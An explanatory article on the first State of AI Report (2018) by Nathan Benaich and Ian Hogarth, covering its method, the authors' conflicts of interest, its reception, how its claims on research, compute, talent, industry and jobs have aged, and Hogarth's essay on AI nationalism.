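# The State of AI Report 2018: the first edition by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth

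## What was the first State of AI Report, and how was it received?

The State of AI Report 2018 is a 156-slide survey of artificial intelligence. Two London investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, published it on 29 June 2018, and it became the first of a yearly series. The series' website, State of AI (2018), still offers it free under a Creative Commons licence. The deck covers research, talent (who works in the field and what they earn), industry and politics. The politics section has more than forty slides on public opinion, jobs and the rivalry between states. The deck then gives eight predictions for the following twelve months on a single slide.

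In *State of AI*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) set out to record "the exponential progress in AI", especially over the previous twelve months. They described the report as a compilation of the most interesting things they had seen, and hoped it would start an informed conversation about AI and its consequences. They already believed that AI was moving very fast, since they called its progress exponential before presenting any evidence.

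Benaich and Hogarth thanked Mary Meeker at the end of the report for the inspiration. Meeker, an American investor, gave presentations on the state of the internet for about twenty years, until 2019. In *AI is going to change our physical world*, Donnelly traces her nickname, "Queen of the Internet", to those slides. The report follows the same format, with a headline on each slide, a chart or a few bullet points underneath, and little connected argument. Its title on SlideShare, a site for sharing presentations, was "The State of Artificial Intelligence in 2018: A Good Old Fashioned Report", presumably a joke about "good old fashioned AI", the name for an early approach based on symbols and logic that researchers had largely dropped by the 1990s.

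### The authors in 2018

Benaich came to investing from biology, with a degree from Williams College and a Cambridge PhD in computational and experimental cancer biology. By mid-2018, Benaich had a new investment firm, Air Street Capital, and was also a venture partner at Point Nine Capital. A free survey could also advertise the new firm.

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, and for a master's project built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies. Hogarth then co-founded Songkick, a concert service with 17 million monthly users, and ran it until early 2016, according to the music company The Orchard. When the deck came out, Hogarth was an angel investor, with personal money in over 30 startups. A year later, KDnuggets' *State of AI Report 2019* (2019) put the number above 50.

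Neither Nathan Benaich nor Ian Hogarth was an AI researcher by profession, but both had technical training close to the subject, which shows in their choice of examples. The first worked example in the research slides is a program that detects skin cancer, and the healthcare case study is about breast cancer.

### The terms they used

Two slides of definitions come before the main survey. Benaich and Hogarth defined AI loosely, as a discipline that aims to create intelligent machines, and acknowledged that the term had become a catch-all. Most of what they covered is machine learning, in which software improves at a task by learning from data instead of following hand-written rules. To catch spam, a programmer could write a list of suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and an algorithm adjusts the software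 until its sorting matches theirs. Engineers call this process training and the resulting software a model.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each layer processes the output of the previous layer. Training changes how strongly the units influence each other. In a network for images, early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to whole objects.

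Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment (in the deck, usually a game), receives rewards or penalties, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that earn rewards. Researchers often combine reinforcement learning with deep learning. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google's AI lab DeepMind, was a neural network that learned Go by playing against itself.

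### How they made it

In their conclusion, Benaich and Hogarth described the deck as a snapshot of "all the things that caught our attention" over the year. They gave no other rule for what to include and named no reviewers. Many of the figures came from other people. The estimate of 22,000 PhD-educated AI researchers and engineers came from Element AI, a Canadian company, and the polling came from the Pew Research Center and the Brookings Institution. The counts of papers at the big conferences were credited by Twitter handle to the people who made them, including the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Benaich and Hogarth had three years of data on the share of women at NIPS, then the largest machine learning conference, and in a footnote they asked readers to send in statistics on race or anything else.

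Two people can put a report together quickly this way, but mistakes get through. The slide introducing the Brookings survey dates the fieldwork to 9–11 May 2018 but the publication to May 2017.

The natural comparison is the AI Index, a not-for-profit project that grew out of a long-running Stanford study of AI and published its first report in 2017. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) came from a steering committee of nine people from universities, companies and research institutes, along with a project manager. The stated aim in the first AI Index report, in a passage that Christian quotes on the blog *Learning Ecosystems*, was to help along "an informed conversation about AI that is grounded in data". Benaich and Hogarth described their own aim in almost the same words, but without the reference to data.

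The AI Index and the State of AI Report used different methods. The introduction to the Index's 2018 edition, included in the Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence index* (2018), describes updating the previous year's metrics annually as critical to the Index's mission. It also acknowledges that the 2017 edition focused heavily on North America. The committee behind the Index made the data for its metrics public, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018), so outsiders can check a measure and follow it from year to year. They can't do this with a list of things that caught Benaich and Hogarth's attention, or tell what the two saw and left out.

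The looser method let Benaich and Hogarth include whatever seemed to matter that year, such as a blocked takeover or a staff petition at Google, without waiting for someone to build a dataset on it. They also published more than five months before the AI Index's 2018 edition. Neither project had much competition. That December, VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2018) described the AI Index as "one of very few attempts" at a comprehensive look at the AI industry.

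### Conflicts of interest

Benaich and Hogarth selected material by taste, which matters more because they had interests in some of the companies they cited. On the last slide before the back cover, they disclosed that they were investors in or advisers to these companies, either personally or through funds. They listed ten startups (Accelerated Dynamics, Avidbots, GTN.ai, Kheiron Medical, LabGenius, Mapillary, Optimal Labs, Ravelin, Tractable and TwentyBN) and eight public companies (Alphabet, NVIDIA, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, Baidu, Amazon and Alibaba). They did not specify which of them had each interest, how large it was, or which slides it related to.

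The public companies are probably less of a worry, since a favourable slide will hardly move Alphabet's share price. A startup looking for customers and its next round of funding has more to gain from one.

In the research slides, Benaich and Hogarth argued that computer vision systems could name the objects in a picture but made obvious mistakes about the scene because they lacked common sense about people and things. They presented deep learning on labelled videos of people doing things with objects as a promising remedy. The first dataset they showed was TwentyBN's "Something something".

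That dataset was TwentyBN's. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. Eleven of the fourteen authors gave TwentyBN email addresses, and they planned to release the videos through the company's website. They gave crowdworkers captions with gaps in them, like dropping something into something, and the workers chose the objects, filmed themselves and filled in the gaps. The usual procedure was to collect videos first and then pay people to label them. By mid-2017, 1,133 workers had produced 108,499 clips, each two to six seconds long.

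On the next slide, Benaich and Hogarth explained how to enlist people to act out such videos. On the one after, they showed captions from a model that had learned from "crowd-acted data", under a headline announcing that such models "can actually understand the verbs" in video. Crowd acting was TwentyBN's term, and Goyal and colleagues printed it with a trademark sign. The deck therefore praises a startup's approach for three consecutive slides, and declares more than a hundred slides later that at least one of the report's authors had an interest in the company.

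The size on the slide also looks wrong. Benaich and Hogarth put the dataset at more than a million videos, but a later version held 220,847, according to *Something-Something V2* by CodeSOTA, which tracks AI benchmarks. They may have been counting everything TwentyBN had filmed. These problems don't make the dataset a bad choice. CodeSOTA describes it as widely used, and an author with no stake might well have picked it too, but might have been more hesitant to write "understand".

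Hogarth had handled the same problem better a couple of weeks earlier in *AI Nationalism*, an essay on how states would come to fund, protect and control their own AI industries. There he disclosed a stake in the cleaning-robot maker Avidbots in the same sentence that first mentioned the company. Avidbots is also on the deck's list, and the deck has a category for self-driving cleaning robots, but readers have to connect the two themselves.

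### Reception

The surviving reactions from 2018 are friendly, and most come from newsletters and blogs. In *Issue #21* of the newsletter *Thoughts in Between*, Clifford called the deck an "excellent Mary Meeker-style report" and thought all 156 slides were worth reading. Clifford particularly recommended the slides on reinforcement learning and on public opinion, where "Don't know" was nearly always the most popular answer.

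Matt Clifford had ties to the report, however. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people at the very start of building a company, and mentioned in passing that six of its startups appear in the deck. Hogarth had also thanked both Clifford and Benaich for feedback on the essay. The circle of people surveying AI in 2018 was small, and the same line of thanks includes Jack Clark of OpenAI, who sat on the AI Index's steering committee.

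Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing (software that handles human language), made the only known specific criticism from the time. In *RL and teamwork, tracking the state of AI*, he called the deck "super comprehensive" but added in brackets that it covered transfer learning only in computer vision. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to learn another with less data. A year later, *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) covered transfer learning in language, describing models that train on large collections of text and then adapt to many tasks.

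The longest treatment of the deck was *The State of AI* (Strickland, 2018), a 50-minute episode of the podcast *TechStuff* released on 16 July, though much of it was about AI in general. Jonathan Strickland called Benaich and Hogarth "the researchers" throughout and did not mention that they were investors or that they had declared conflicts of interest. He also credited them with figures they had only collected, such as Element AI's estimate of 22,000 specialists. Listeners who had not seen the disclosure on the deck's last page could easily have taken the deck for a research study.

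A Chinese developer who listed the slides in a reading list on Tencent Cloud was better informed, introducing Benaich as a London venture capitalist who invests in AI and knows the technology fairly well. The developer also judged the slides well written. The link in that list carries a tracking tag from "Benedict's newsletter", which looks like the weekly email of Benedict Evans, a technology analyst with a large following in the industry. If so, the deck probably reached many more people than the scattered blog posts suggest. One of those posts, beSpacific's *The State of Artificial Intelligence in 2018* (2018), on a library-news blog, linked to the slides within a week. In October, Scapin (2018) featured them in *Presentation of the Week* on a site of Dawson College in Quebec.

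Searches turn up no other 2018 story about the deck in a large news outlet, no academic citation and no lengthy critique. Other responses may exist, since people tend to discuss slide decks on social media, where the discussion then disappears. The lack of criticism is poor evidence that the slides are accurate, because nobody seems to have checked them publicly.

### Later editions

In a newsletter in early 2019, Benaich (2019) announced a second edition "back by popular demand" and asked readers to suggest material. It came out on 28 June 2019 with a new section on China and Benaich and Hogarth's grades for their own 2018 predictions. In *Issue #71*, Clifford again told readers to read the whole report, and this time a data science site and a music company's newsletter also covered it.

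The report has appeared every October since 2020. Hogarth remained co-author until 2022, and Benaich has been the sole author since 2023, according to Benaich's *State of AI Report*, a reference page for the series. Later editions have filled some of the gaps in the 2018 report. Practitioners from industry and research review Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, and safety is now one of its main themes. The 2025 edition included original data from a survey of more than 1,200 people who work with AI. For the 2026 edition, Benaich advertised a paid job of about 30 days, with duties that included fact-checking and coordinating peer review.

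Benaich calls the series independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but its publisher, Air Street Capital, still has a financial interest in the field. The firm invests in AI companies and has since raised a $232 million third fund. State of AI released the latest edition on 8 October 2026.

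## What did it report about research, talent, industry and jobs, and how has that aged?

### Transfer learning

Benaich and Hogarth opened their research slides with transfer learning, which lets a model learn a new task from less data. This matters a lot in medicine, where a specialist has to spend time labelling each example.

Their example was the program that detects skin cancer. It began as Inception v3, a Google network for recognising everyday objects. According to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, the network first learned from 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. This taught it to pick out edges, textures and shapes, which are as useful in a photograph of a mole as in one of a dog. The researchers then trained it further on 129,450 clinical images of 2,032 skin diseases, so it didn't have to learn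 those basic features from scratch.

They compared the model with 21 dermatologists, who looked at images and decided whether to biopsy or treat each lesion. Each doctor's answers give two numbers: the share of dangerous lesions caught and the share of harmless ones left alone. The model instead gives a probability that a lesion is dangerous, so the researchers could choose the threshold above which it was flagged. With a low threshold, the model catches more cancers, but more healthy people are sent for biopsies. Plotting the results for every threshold produces a curve, and most of the dermatologists' points fell below it, which means the model did better than each of those doctors at some threshold.

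Benaich and Hogarth's headline was that the model "outperforms" the dermatologists. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) gave their paper a more modest title, *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, and their project page, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer*, credits the system only with matching "the accuracy of board-certified dermatologists". The modest claim is safer because most but not all of the dermatologists' points lay below the model's curve, and a doctor in a clinic can also touch the lesion and ask how long it has been there. Later comparisons had mixed results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes one study in which seven dermatologists beat a network at telling early from invasive melanoma, and another in which an app was more accurate than 36 dermatologists.

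The general claim on these slides has aged better than the headline. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that a model pre-trained on many problems would "internalise an increasingly rich understanding of the world", which they called a key step towards more general AI. This fairly describes how today's large language models came about, although the deck applied the idea only to images.

### The case for more computing power

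The report devotes about twenty slides to chips. It argues that models make fewer mistakes when they have more data to learn from and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and that both increase the amount of arithmetic in training. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built for video games and other graphics, suit this work because they do many calculations at once, and developers can spread the training over many of them. In the report's example, training on 32 GPUs was 25 times faster than training on one and reached the same accuracy.

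To show how far this had gone, Benaich and Hogarth used a chart of the computing power behind well-known AI systems. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is at one end, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2017, is at the other, with 300,000 times as much. The figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The unit there is the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each capable of 0.00158 petaflops. OpenAI assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time, and multiplied:

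2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For AlexNet, the total was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, so the 300,000-fold increase is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, training compute was clearly growing, by roughly tenfold a year.

Better chips cost more per hour to rent, so Benaich and Hogarth concluded that financial resources limit progress. But the cost of a training run also depends on how long it takes. If a chip costs twice as much per hour but finishes in a third of the time, the run costs a third less. They made this point with Google's AI chip, the TPUv2, which cost more per hour than its rival but trained an image classifier to a set accuracy for less. A company with better models then earns more money and collects more user data, which it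 uses to build bigger models, and the cycle repeats.

This argument has held up very well. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars, and thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon. NVIDIA, which makes most of these GPUs, earned almost 20% of its revenue from data centres then and earns most of it from them now.

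Benaich and Hogarth headlined one hardware slide with a claim that has aged badly, that GPUs are "not really needed for inference" (running a model after training). They cited Facebook, which used GPUs mainly for training and served its users with ordinary processors (CPUs) because its data centres had plenty of spare ones. This was sensible for the models of the time, but a large language model has to read billions of parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them for each fragment of a word it produces. CPUs are too slow for this at scale, so companies run such models on GPUs or specialised chips like Google's. Small models still run well on CPUs.

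In the source for the report's chart, OpenAI gave a hint of this by remarking that most neural-network computing in 2018 already went to inference. Any firm that uses most of its computing for inference has a good reason to buy faster inference chips as soon as its models outgrow the old ones.

### Games, bias and fooled models

The slides on reinforcement learning mention AlphaGo Zero again, but under the wrong name. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that AlphaZero became superhuman after 40 days of training, while Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) says it mastered Go in "mere hours". The 40 days appear to belong to AlphaGo Zero, the earlier system, which played only Go. Synced also confuses the two, crediting AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero's 300,000-fold figure. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* treats them as separate systems and estimates that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the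 computing power to match AlphaGo Zero. The mistake therefore hides a large gain in efficiency within about a year.

The other main example was OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against themselves. Benaich and Hogarth thought it notable that the agents could cooperate well enough to beat human teams in a game with so much of the map hidden and so many possible actions. They were right to pick it out. In April 2019 the system won two games against the world champions, and *State of AI Report 2019* reports a 99.4% win rate over 7,257 competitive games against the public.

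They also showed where models failed. Turkish pronouns don't mark gender, so a sentence translated from English into Turkish and back by Google Translate could return with "he" and "she" swapped to fit a stereotype. Benaich and Hogarth traced most bias of this kind to training data that leaves groups out or carries prejudiced labels. Three slides covered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda made a model classify it as a gibbon. A specially designed sticker made a model detect a toaster wherever the sticker appeared, and another attack made a vision system miss pedestrians at a zebra crossing. The heading on the toaster slide describes such changes as imperceptible, which is true of the noise but not of the sticker.

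Benaich and Hogarth made smaller errors in the slides on network design. They dated AlexNet to 2013 instead of 2012, and reported "significant reductions" in accuracy on the ImageNet competition when they must have meant reductions in error.

### The missing language models

The deck has no slide on language models, which learn from large amounts of text by predicting words. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, had been public for a year. OpenAI released GPT-1 on 11 June 2018, less than three weeks before the deck came out. GPT-1 combined a Transformer with the kind of pre-training that Benaich and Hogarth recommended for images.

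The omission of GPT-1 is understandable, since a 156-slide report can't change much in its last weeks. The omission of the Transformer is harder to excuse. Part of the explanation may be that Benaich and Hogarth paid so much attention to spectacular uses of computing power. OpenAI's analysis mentioned the Transformer paper in an appendix on results that had needed only modest computing. Training the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took, so it would barely have registered on a chart of the biggest training runs. Yet needing so little computing was part of the Transformer's importance. OpenAI later calculated that it beat an older translation system with 61 times less training computation.

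Few outsiders in mid-2018 expected language models to take over the field, so the gap reflects the time more than Benaich and Hogarth's competence. Still, Ruder's complaint about transfer learning showed that the gap was noticeable even then. *State of AI Report 2019* made pre-trained language models a main story and compared the change to what ImageNet had done for computer vision.

### Talent

Both of the deck's estimates of the AI workforce came from Element AI, a Canadian company. Its "22,000 PhD educated AI researchers and engineers" is rounded from 22,064, the count given in BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI*. Element AI reached this count by searching LinkedIn for people with a PhD whose profiles mentioned AI, a concept such as deep learning, and a programming tool such as Python. The count so leaves out everyone without a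 doctorate and most people in countries where few use LinkedIn, including China.

The result also depends heavily on the search settings. BetaKit reports that Element AI required a PhD from 2015 or earlier, so that candidates would have some work experience. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a syndicated Bloomberg story, says instead that the search covered only PhDs earned since 2015. IndustryWeek's version fits the numbers better, because Element AI said that dropping the date limit raised the total to as many as 90,000, and two or three years of new graduates could hardly account for the other 68,000.

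Other companies' estimates were very different. The Chinese internet company Tencent had estimated 200,000 to 300,000 researchers and practitioners, and Diffbot, a firm that gathers data from the web, found 720,325 people with machine learning skills, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. These counts measure different things. *US AI Workforce*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that there is no agreed definition of an AI expert. Element AI sold AI services to companies that couldn't hire their own specialists, so it had an obvious incentive to make talent look scarce, as IndustryWeek pointed out. Element AI's chief executive replied that the aim was to get governments and universities to train more people.

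A year later, Element AI (2019) counted 36,524 specialists, about two-thirds more. Universities don't train people that fast, so some of the increase probably reflects changes in the search or in how people describe themselves online.

The deck's "5,000 high-level researchers" is a rounded count of people who published and presented at AI conferences. BetaKit puts the number at 5,400. The count measures academic visibility, mostly at English-language events, so it excludes an engineer who runs a large company's recommendation system but never publishes.

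Benaich and Hogarth quoted DeepMind's staff costs of $138 million for 400 employees, or $345,000 each. This average includes administrators, and staff costs usually cover pensions and employer's taxes as well as salaries, so it isn't what a typical researcher took home. But DeepMind was still growing towards 400 people that year, so dividing by 400 probably understates the cost per employee. On the same slide, they reported that OpenAI paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. They rightly labelled this evidence anecdotal.

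The deck's figure for Google's influence looks wrong. According to the deck, 6.3% of the papers accepted at ICML 2017, a leading machine learning conference, had an author from Google or DeepMind. But Google Research's *Google at ICML 2017* (2017) lists 38 papers by Google staff, and Paper Copilot's *ICML 2017 Venue Overview* counts 434 accepted papers, which makes Google's share 8.8% before adding DeepMind's own papers. Karpathy, whom the slide credits, may have calculated Google and DeepMind's share of all the institutions named on papers, which would be lower because many papers name several.

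Benaich and Hogarth reported that the share had doubled by the next conference. Industry as a whole was more visible there. NAVER LABS Europe's *ICML 2018 a machine learning conference that's reinforcing itself* (2018) cites estimates that companies contributed to 20–25% of papers in 2017 and about 45% in 2018, though the two estimates came from different people. Google's dominance of the conference didn't last. It presented over 140 papers in 2025, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025), but Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* counts 3,260 acceptances, so Google's share was a little over 4%. A share of papers is also a poor guide to who leads in AI, because it gives a minor result the same weight as the Transformer.

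Women made up 17% of those attending the NIPS conference in 2017, up from 13% in 2015. Benaich and Hogarth compared this with Google, where women made up 20% of technical staff. The NIPS figure counts registrations, which were open to anyone, including students and recruiters, so it doesn't measure authorship or employment. Element AI found a similar share of women, 18%, among authors at 21 leading AI conferences.

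### Industry

The industry slides cover about a dozen sectors, most in the same format. One slide describes the commercial pressure under the question "Why now?" The next lists where and how companies are using machine learning effectively, with selected examples.

Benaich and Hogarth reported that developing a drug takes ten years and costs $2.6 billion, and that fewer than one candidate in ten succeeds. They described two uses of AI in drug discovery. In the first, software maps how drugs, diseases and side effects relate to one another and suggests new uses for existing medicines. In the second, a model trained on the rules by which chemists design and make molecules proposes new ones. It was not yet known whether any such drug had worked in patients, and they made a prediction about it.

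The format is good for explaining why a company might want machine learning, but poor for showing that it helps. The question includes the word "effectively", but the answers mostly describe what a product is for. Under enterprise automation, the first answer is a type of software that Benaich and Hogarth admit does "not [use] machine learning per se". They did offer a result in materials science, where scientists had tested 6,000 recipes for metallic glass in 50 years and a Stanford laboratory created and screened 20,000 in one year. They called this research and development "sped up by 167x!" The arithmetic is right, but it compares rates of testing, and faster testing only speeds up development if someone finds a useful material and can manufacture it.

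This part of the deck misstates two events. According to the deck, more than 4,500 Google employees signed "a petition to quit" if the company went on supplying Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the letter, they asked Google's chief executive to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. It contained no threat to resign, although about a dozen employees did leave in protest. The slide on privacy also mentions "Equifax's heist of data" about 146 million people, but Equifax, a credit-reporting company, was the victim of that theft.

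### Public opinion

Benaich and Hogarth reported two American surveys. The Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults about automation in May 2017. A year later, the Brookings Institution used Google's survey service to ask 1,535 adult internet users about AI. Brookings weighted the answers by age, gender and region to resemble the online population, but people who rarely go online had no chance to take part.

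In the Pew survey, 18% said they personally knew someone who had lost a job, pay or hours to automation. This differs from the share of workers affected, because dozens of friends and relatives can know of the same redundancy, and people may blame automation for a decision that had other causes. Younger, part-time, Hispanic and lower-income Americans reported the most impact.

"Don't know" was nearly always the most popular answer in the Brookings survey, as Clifford noticed at the time. Respondents who had an opinion tended to expect AI to make their lives easier, but also to reduce privacy and destroy jobs. They also tended to see it as a threat to human beings and to want government to regulate it. The slide headlines present these as the views of the public.

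### Jobs

Benaich and Hogarth were rightly cautious about automation's effect on the labour market. They showed that US unemployment was at a 17-year low, but that routine jobs had stagnated, pay had fallen behind productivity and workers' share of national income had declined. They wrote that it was "hard to say for now" how much of this was due to automation, because offshoring, weaker unions, the growth of finance, corporate consolidation and an ageing population could all have had similar effects.

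Benaich and Hogarth set out two schools of thought on how machine learning would affect jobs. Optimists pointed out that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed, and that many new jobs had replaced the ones bank tellers lost to cash machines. Pessimists replied that earlier machines had replaced muscle and routine thinking, whereas machine learning would replicate more and more of human intelligence and reduce the number of well-paid jobs. The report also listed trials of basic income, a regular payment to cover essential needs, as a possible response if the pessimists were right. Finland was paying 2,000 people €560 a month, and Ontario had a pilot for up to 4,000 people on lower incomes. Ontario's new government cancelled the pilot about a month after the report came out.

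Much of the deck's evidence on automation concerned factories, warehouses and shops. It reported 2 million industrial robots worldwide, growing by 12% a year, and cited an analysis in which Amazon was rapidly adding both workers and robots while retail as a whole lost jobs.

State of AI's current summary of the 2018 edition keeps the deck's caution about causes, warning against attributing a change in the labour market to AI simply because AI improved over the same period. To establish a link, researchers would need to know which employers adopted AI and how their hiring changed compared with similar employers that did not.

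## What did the authors mean by AI nationalism?

Benaich and Hogarth headed five slides "AI Nationalism" but didn't define the term. It comes from an essay Hogarth posted on 13 June 2018, after presenting it as a talk to researchers, investors and politicians for nine months. He used it to mean a new kind of geopolitics in which states compete over AI by funding, protecting and controlling their own AI industries.

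### The argument

Hogarth started from the claim that machine learning will affect every sector. He compared it with nuclear technology, which has civilian and military uses, and with oil, which people first burned in lamps and later needed for industry and war. Governments fairly quickly became the main actors in both, and still are.

He then described three ways machine learning could upset the balance between states. It would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up with the strongest economy. It would also bring autonomous weapons and better cyberattacks, which might give an early investor military supremacy. Finally, more general AI could speed up science, so one state might have a working fusion reactor before anyone else. Hogarth suspected faster science would be the most destabilising. He presented these outcomes as extreme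 cases, but his argument holds even if they are unlikely, as long as they alarm governments enough to act.

Governments outside the US and China would have more reason for alarm. Hogarth counted seven companies that dominated commercial AI, all based in those two countries: Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. No other country had what he called domestic champions. Other countries would lose jobs to automation and have trouble taxing the companies that profited. Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected such countries to become economic dependents of China or the US, accepting welfare subsidies in return for letting the companies operate. Hogarth thought this would amount to a new kind of colonialism.

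Last, Hogarth argued that competition between states makes AI advance faster. He mostly used "arms race" figuratively, for a contest in which part of each side's gain depends on being ahead of the other. He cited a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, and estimated that states spent about a tenth as much. But states can move fast once they start. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, went from no employees to more than 100,000 within three years. Hogarth wrote that a similar change in how states view AI could multiply investment by 10 to 100.

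Investment has since grown more than tenfold, but companies have supplied most of the money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely on data centres for AI. Hogarth was right that investment would grow greatly, but competition between companies probably drove that growth more than competition between states did.

### The nine policy levers

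Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI:

1. Fund research or universities working on machine learning.
2. Help set standards and regulations that suit its own concerns and companies.
3. Invest indirectly, by subsidising venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of its domestic champions, as Chinese national and local governments had for SenseTime, a computer vision company.
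6. Block foreign companies from acquiring its AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise the key ones.

The list is ordered roughly by how often governments had used each measure over the previous decade, but it also runs more or less from mild to drastic. Hogarth expected governments to use the measures near the bottom much more over the next few years. He thought political leaders would start asking whether to block the sale of important AI startups, or even reverse sales that had already gone through.

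### The DeepMind example

Hogarth was thinking of Google's purchase of DeepMind for £400 million in 2014. The London lab's software had already learned to play Atari games, but its Go program had not yet beaten a world champion. British politicians hardly noticed the sale. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the big technology companies, found only one mention of DeepMind in Parliament's official record that year, in a House of Lords debate several months later.

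Hogarth asked whether the British government should have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind, and whether it should now buy the company back and make it independent. He called DeepMind arguably the most important AI lab in the world and found it hard to believe that Britain wouldn't be better off if the lab were still independent. He thought there was almost no price at which Google would sell it to a competitor.

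Hogarth acknowledged the case for the sale. He thought Google had been an excellent owner, and estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars by 2018 without any revenue, which would have been difficult for a startup in 2014. The AI Now Institute adds that DeepMind gave access to computing power as a reason for selling. If the sale had been blocked, somebody else would have had to pay for the computers and the researchers, and Hogarth didn't say who.

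Hogarth's proposal that Britain buy DeepMind back from Google also lacked a practical plan. He wondered whether Google would want $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion. Even the lowest price was roughly six times the public money in Britain's newly announced AI plan, which was about £600 million. He also gave no legal route for undoing a four-year-old purchase. By his own account, neither main party was interested. Conservative MPs kept bringing up British Leyland, a carmaker that the state had rescued in the 1970s without lasting success, while Labour's leaders wanted to nationalise railways and water companies.

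The example is more convincing as a diagnosis of Britain's position. The AI Now Institute cites a calculation that Britain's share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9% without DeepMind. In 2023 Tony Blair, a former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, called for a new national AI laboratory. According to Times Higher Education, their report described the country as "overly dependent on a single US-owned and funded entity". By then Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team, which makes separating DeepMind from Google much harder.

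Hogarth also named British companies that were still independent, including the chipmaker Graphcore and the cybersecurity company Darktrace, and asked what the government would do if a large foreign company made an offer. His answer was "At present, nothing." In 2024 SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore, and the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace. By then Britain had wider powers to block such deals on national security grounds, but it let both go ahead.

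### What Hogarth wanted

Hogarth called nationalism "a dangerous path" and stressed that predicting it did not mean welcoming it, though the DeepMind example alone could suggest that he did. He drew on George Orwell, who described patriotism as a defensive devotion to one's own way of life and nationalism as a desire for power over others. Hogarth thought defensive "AI Patriotism" would be good in the short term for smaller countries such as the UK, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, because it would give them a say when states negotiated over AI.

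In the long term, Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a non-profit organisation somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He admitted that it would be naive to expect this soon. He gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, as an example of a step in the right direction. It set up a profit-making arm less than a year later.

The essay's least developed argument is that defensive patriotism could lead to a public good. Hogarth believed that stronger small countries would make global cooperation more likely, but he didn't explain how. He proposed that labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI lead something like the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. That plan failed because the US and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other, and Hogarth expected AI to increase distrust between countries.

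### What the deck kept

Benaich and Hogarth gave each of five national or European plans its own slide.

| Government | Announced | Money | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | July 2017 | $2.1 billion for an AI park in Beijing | World leadership and a $150 billion AI industry by 2030 |
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion over five years | Opening up public data, including health data |
| South Korea | March 2016, expanded May 2018 | $2 billion through 2022; $1 billion for semiconductors through 2029 | Six new institutes; a place in the global top four by 2022 |
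| European Commission | April 2018 | €1.5 billion through 2020; a call for €20 billion of investment | Ethical guidelines by the end of 2018 |
| UK | April 2018 | £603 million of public money; £300 million of private money | 1,000 AI-related PhDs by 2025 |

These sums are a poor measure of each country's effort because they cover different periods and the UK's includes private money. China's $150 billion is the size of the industry it hoped to have, not a budget, and the $2.1 billion is for a single park. Hogarth's essay had also described a Chinese state fund for semiconductors, launched in 2014 with 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion). The slide on China's plan omits this fund, which makes China's effort look about as large as South Korea's.

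On the next slide, Benaich and Hogarth write that the US led China "on almost every measure other than data". Hogarth's figures in the essay were less favourable to the US. He reported that Chinese startups had received 48% of the world's AI startup funding in 2017, up from 11% a year earlier, which leaves little room for an American lead on that measure. He also quoted an estimate by Andrew Moore, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, that China's share of papers submitted to big AI conferences had risen from 5% to 50% in a decade, but he added that researchers in North America and Europe were still the most influential.

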